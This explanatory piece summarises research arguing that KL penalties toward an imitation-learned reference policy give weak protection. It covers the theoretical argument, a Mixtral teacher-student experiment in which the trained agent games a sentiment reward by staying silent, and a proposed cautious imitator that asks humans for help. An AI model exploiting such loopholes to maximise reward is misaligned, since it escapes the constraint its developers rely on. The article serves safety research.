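Once training ends, nobody compares the answers before the model acts on them. Developers rely partly on the reference penalty to keep the model's behaviour close to what people would do. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue that this penalty gives weak protection when the reference policy was trained to imitate people.

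An agent can do things a person never would, even if both have a small KL divergence from the imitator. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. If the agent behaves exactly like the imitator, its penalty is zero. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001, so the imitator looks accurate, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

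A reward-maximising agent can make this much worse, because it can seek out actions that the imitator has too little evidence to rule out. The most rewarding behaviour is among the hardest to rule out, because a careful imitator gives simple explanations more probability, and a short program can describe a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, such as "search for the plan with the most reward and follow it".

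The proof concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might describe the person, halving a program's initial probability for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts the person well, there is a modified copy that behaves identically until some event first happens, then maximises reward. This copy fits all the data from before the event as well as the original does, like the doomed world in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem.

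If the modification takes *b* bits, the copy has at least 2^(−b) times the original's probability. An agent that waits for the event and then acts like the modified copies adds at most *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, to its divergence. For a 100-bit modification, the total added is at most about 69, however long the new behaviour lasts.

More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Self-driving cars similarly keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

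To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and his co-authors trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL divergence from the reference policy was limited to 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

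With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a budget of 10, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the agent in 89% of comparisons with a budget of 20 and 85% with a budget of 10.

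A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply, so they think Mixtral overestimates the chance of such behaviour, though they didn't measure how often it happens. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple, because silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward.

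### A cautious imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1. PEPO, the pessimistic version of DPO, rescales such probabilities to add up to 1, whereas this imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help.

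In the example used for PEPO, the lowest probabilities were 50%, 10% and 10%, so the cautious imitator would ask the person what to do the other 30% of the time. Unlike in a preference query, the imitator asks before it acts, and the person answers with an action.

The imitator keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. If α is below δ times the initial probability of the correct model, the imitator keeps the correct model forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the correct model starts with a probability of one in a thousand, this guarantee requires α below 0.00001 to limit the chance of ever dropping it to 1%.

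As long as the correct model stays on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator applies to both. If the person would never take some action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no agent with a finite limit can take it.

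The imitator asks less often over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number. This still allows many queries. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.34), the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps. The result also applies only to the imitator acting alone, not to a reward-maximising agent that uses it as a reference policy.

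Nobody has tested the proposal, because the ideal imitator would take far too much computation and no good approximation exists. An ensemble of language models might be a start, but Cohen and his co-authors are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there are strong reasons to think it covers every important possibility. If the models disagree completely, the agent can't act without help. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent can surpass people. Someone would also have to be available to answer its questions after training, when preference raters have usually finished.
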